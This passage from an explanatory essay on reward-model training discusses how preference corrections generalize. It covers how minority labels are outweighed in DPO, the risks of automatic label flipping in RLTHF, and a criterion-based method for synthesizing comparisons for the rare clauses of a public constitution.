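The response that weighs the evidence wins on these 20 comparisons and on other policy questions. Whether a correction generalizes therefore depends on how many labels contradict it and whether the reward model can distinguish the cases where it applies.

A reward model can also apply a correction too broadly. In another dataset, Movva and colleagues found that responses mentioning environmental sustainability did 34 percentage points worse than others. Most of the annotators were on the political left or centre, so they probably marked these responses down because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A reward model could easily learn to penalise the subject even when people ask about it. To prevent this, a project can add comparisons where the correction should not apply.

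Research on minority opinions shows how a minority's labels can be outweighed during training. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small models during DPO and found that they increasingly favoured the majority's choices, while the minority's choices fell further behind. *PAFO* (2026) addresses this by training a reward model on everyone's labels first, then training it further on the minority's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) discards the minority labels that a general reward model already predicts and trains on the rest. This left a half to a third of the data and made each label roughly two to three times as effective.

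That approach keeps the kind of label that Xu and colleagues flipped when they prepared their reference labels. The fourth step of RLTHF could also flip such labels when they come from the judge. If the judge correctly prefers plain text to a table under clause 14, on accessibility, but formatted responses win under most other clauses, the software may flip the label before anyone sees it. A project with a public constitution should send such labels to people instead of flipping them automatically, at least under its rarer clauses.

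It can also create more comparisons for a rare clause. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start from a single written criterion, have a model invent prompts where it might matter, and collect 20 responses to each. A judge scores every response twice, once for how well it meets the criterion and once for overall quality without seeing the criterion. For each pair of responses, let Δ_A be the difference in the first score and Δ_B the difference in the second. The attribution ratio is

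AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B).

If one response leads by 3 points on the criterion and 6 points on overall quality, the ratio of the two leads is 0.5, and much of its advantage probably comes from something other than the criterion. The method requires a ratio of at least 0.6. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law as criteria to make 6,000 comparisons without any human preference labels. Training on these comparisons raised Qwen3-8B's score from 41.3 to 47.9 on one legal test and from 55.6 to 61.6 on another.

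The method has a drawback for public clauses because it keeps a comparison only if the response that meets the criterion also scores higher on overall quality. If the public wants something the judge considers a flaw, such as a plainer or less helpful answer, the filter will discard those comparisons. A project could use the method to write the prompts and responses, skip the quality filter, and have people choose the winners. Even 20 such comparisons for clause 36, on jealousy towards humans, would probably be more useful for training a reward model than the 133 mostly irrelevant ones it would get by chance.
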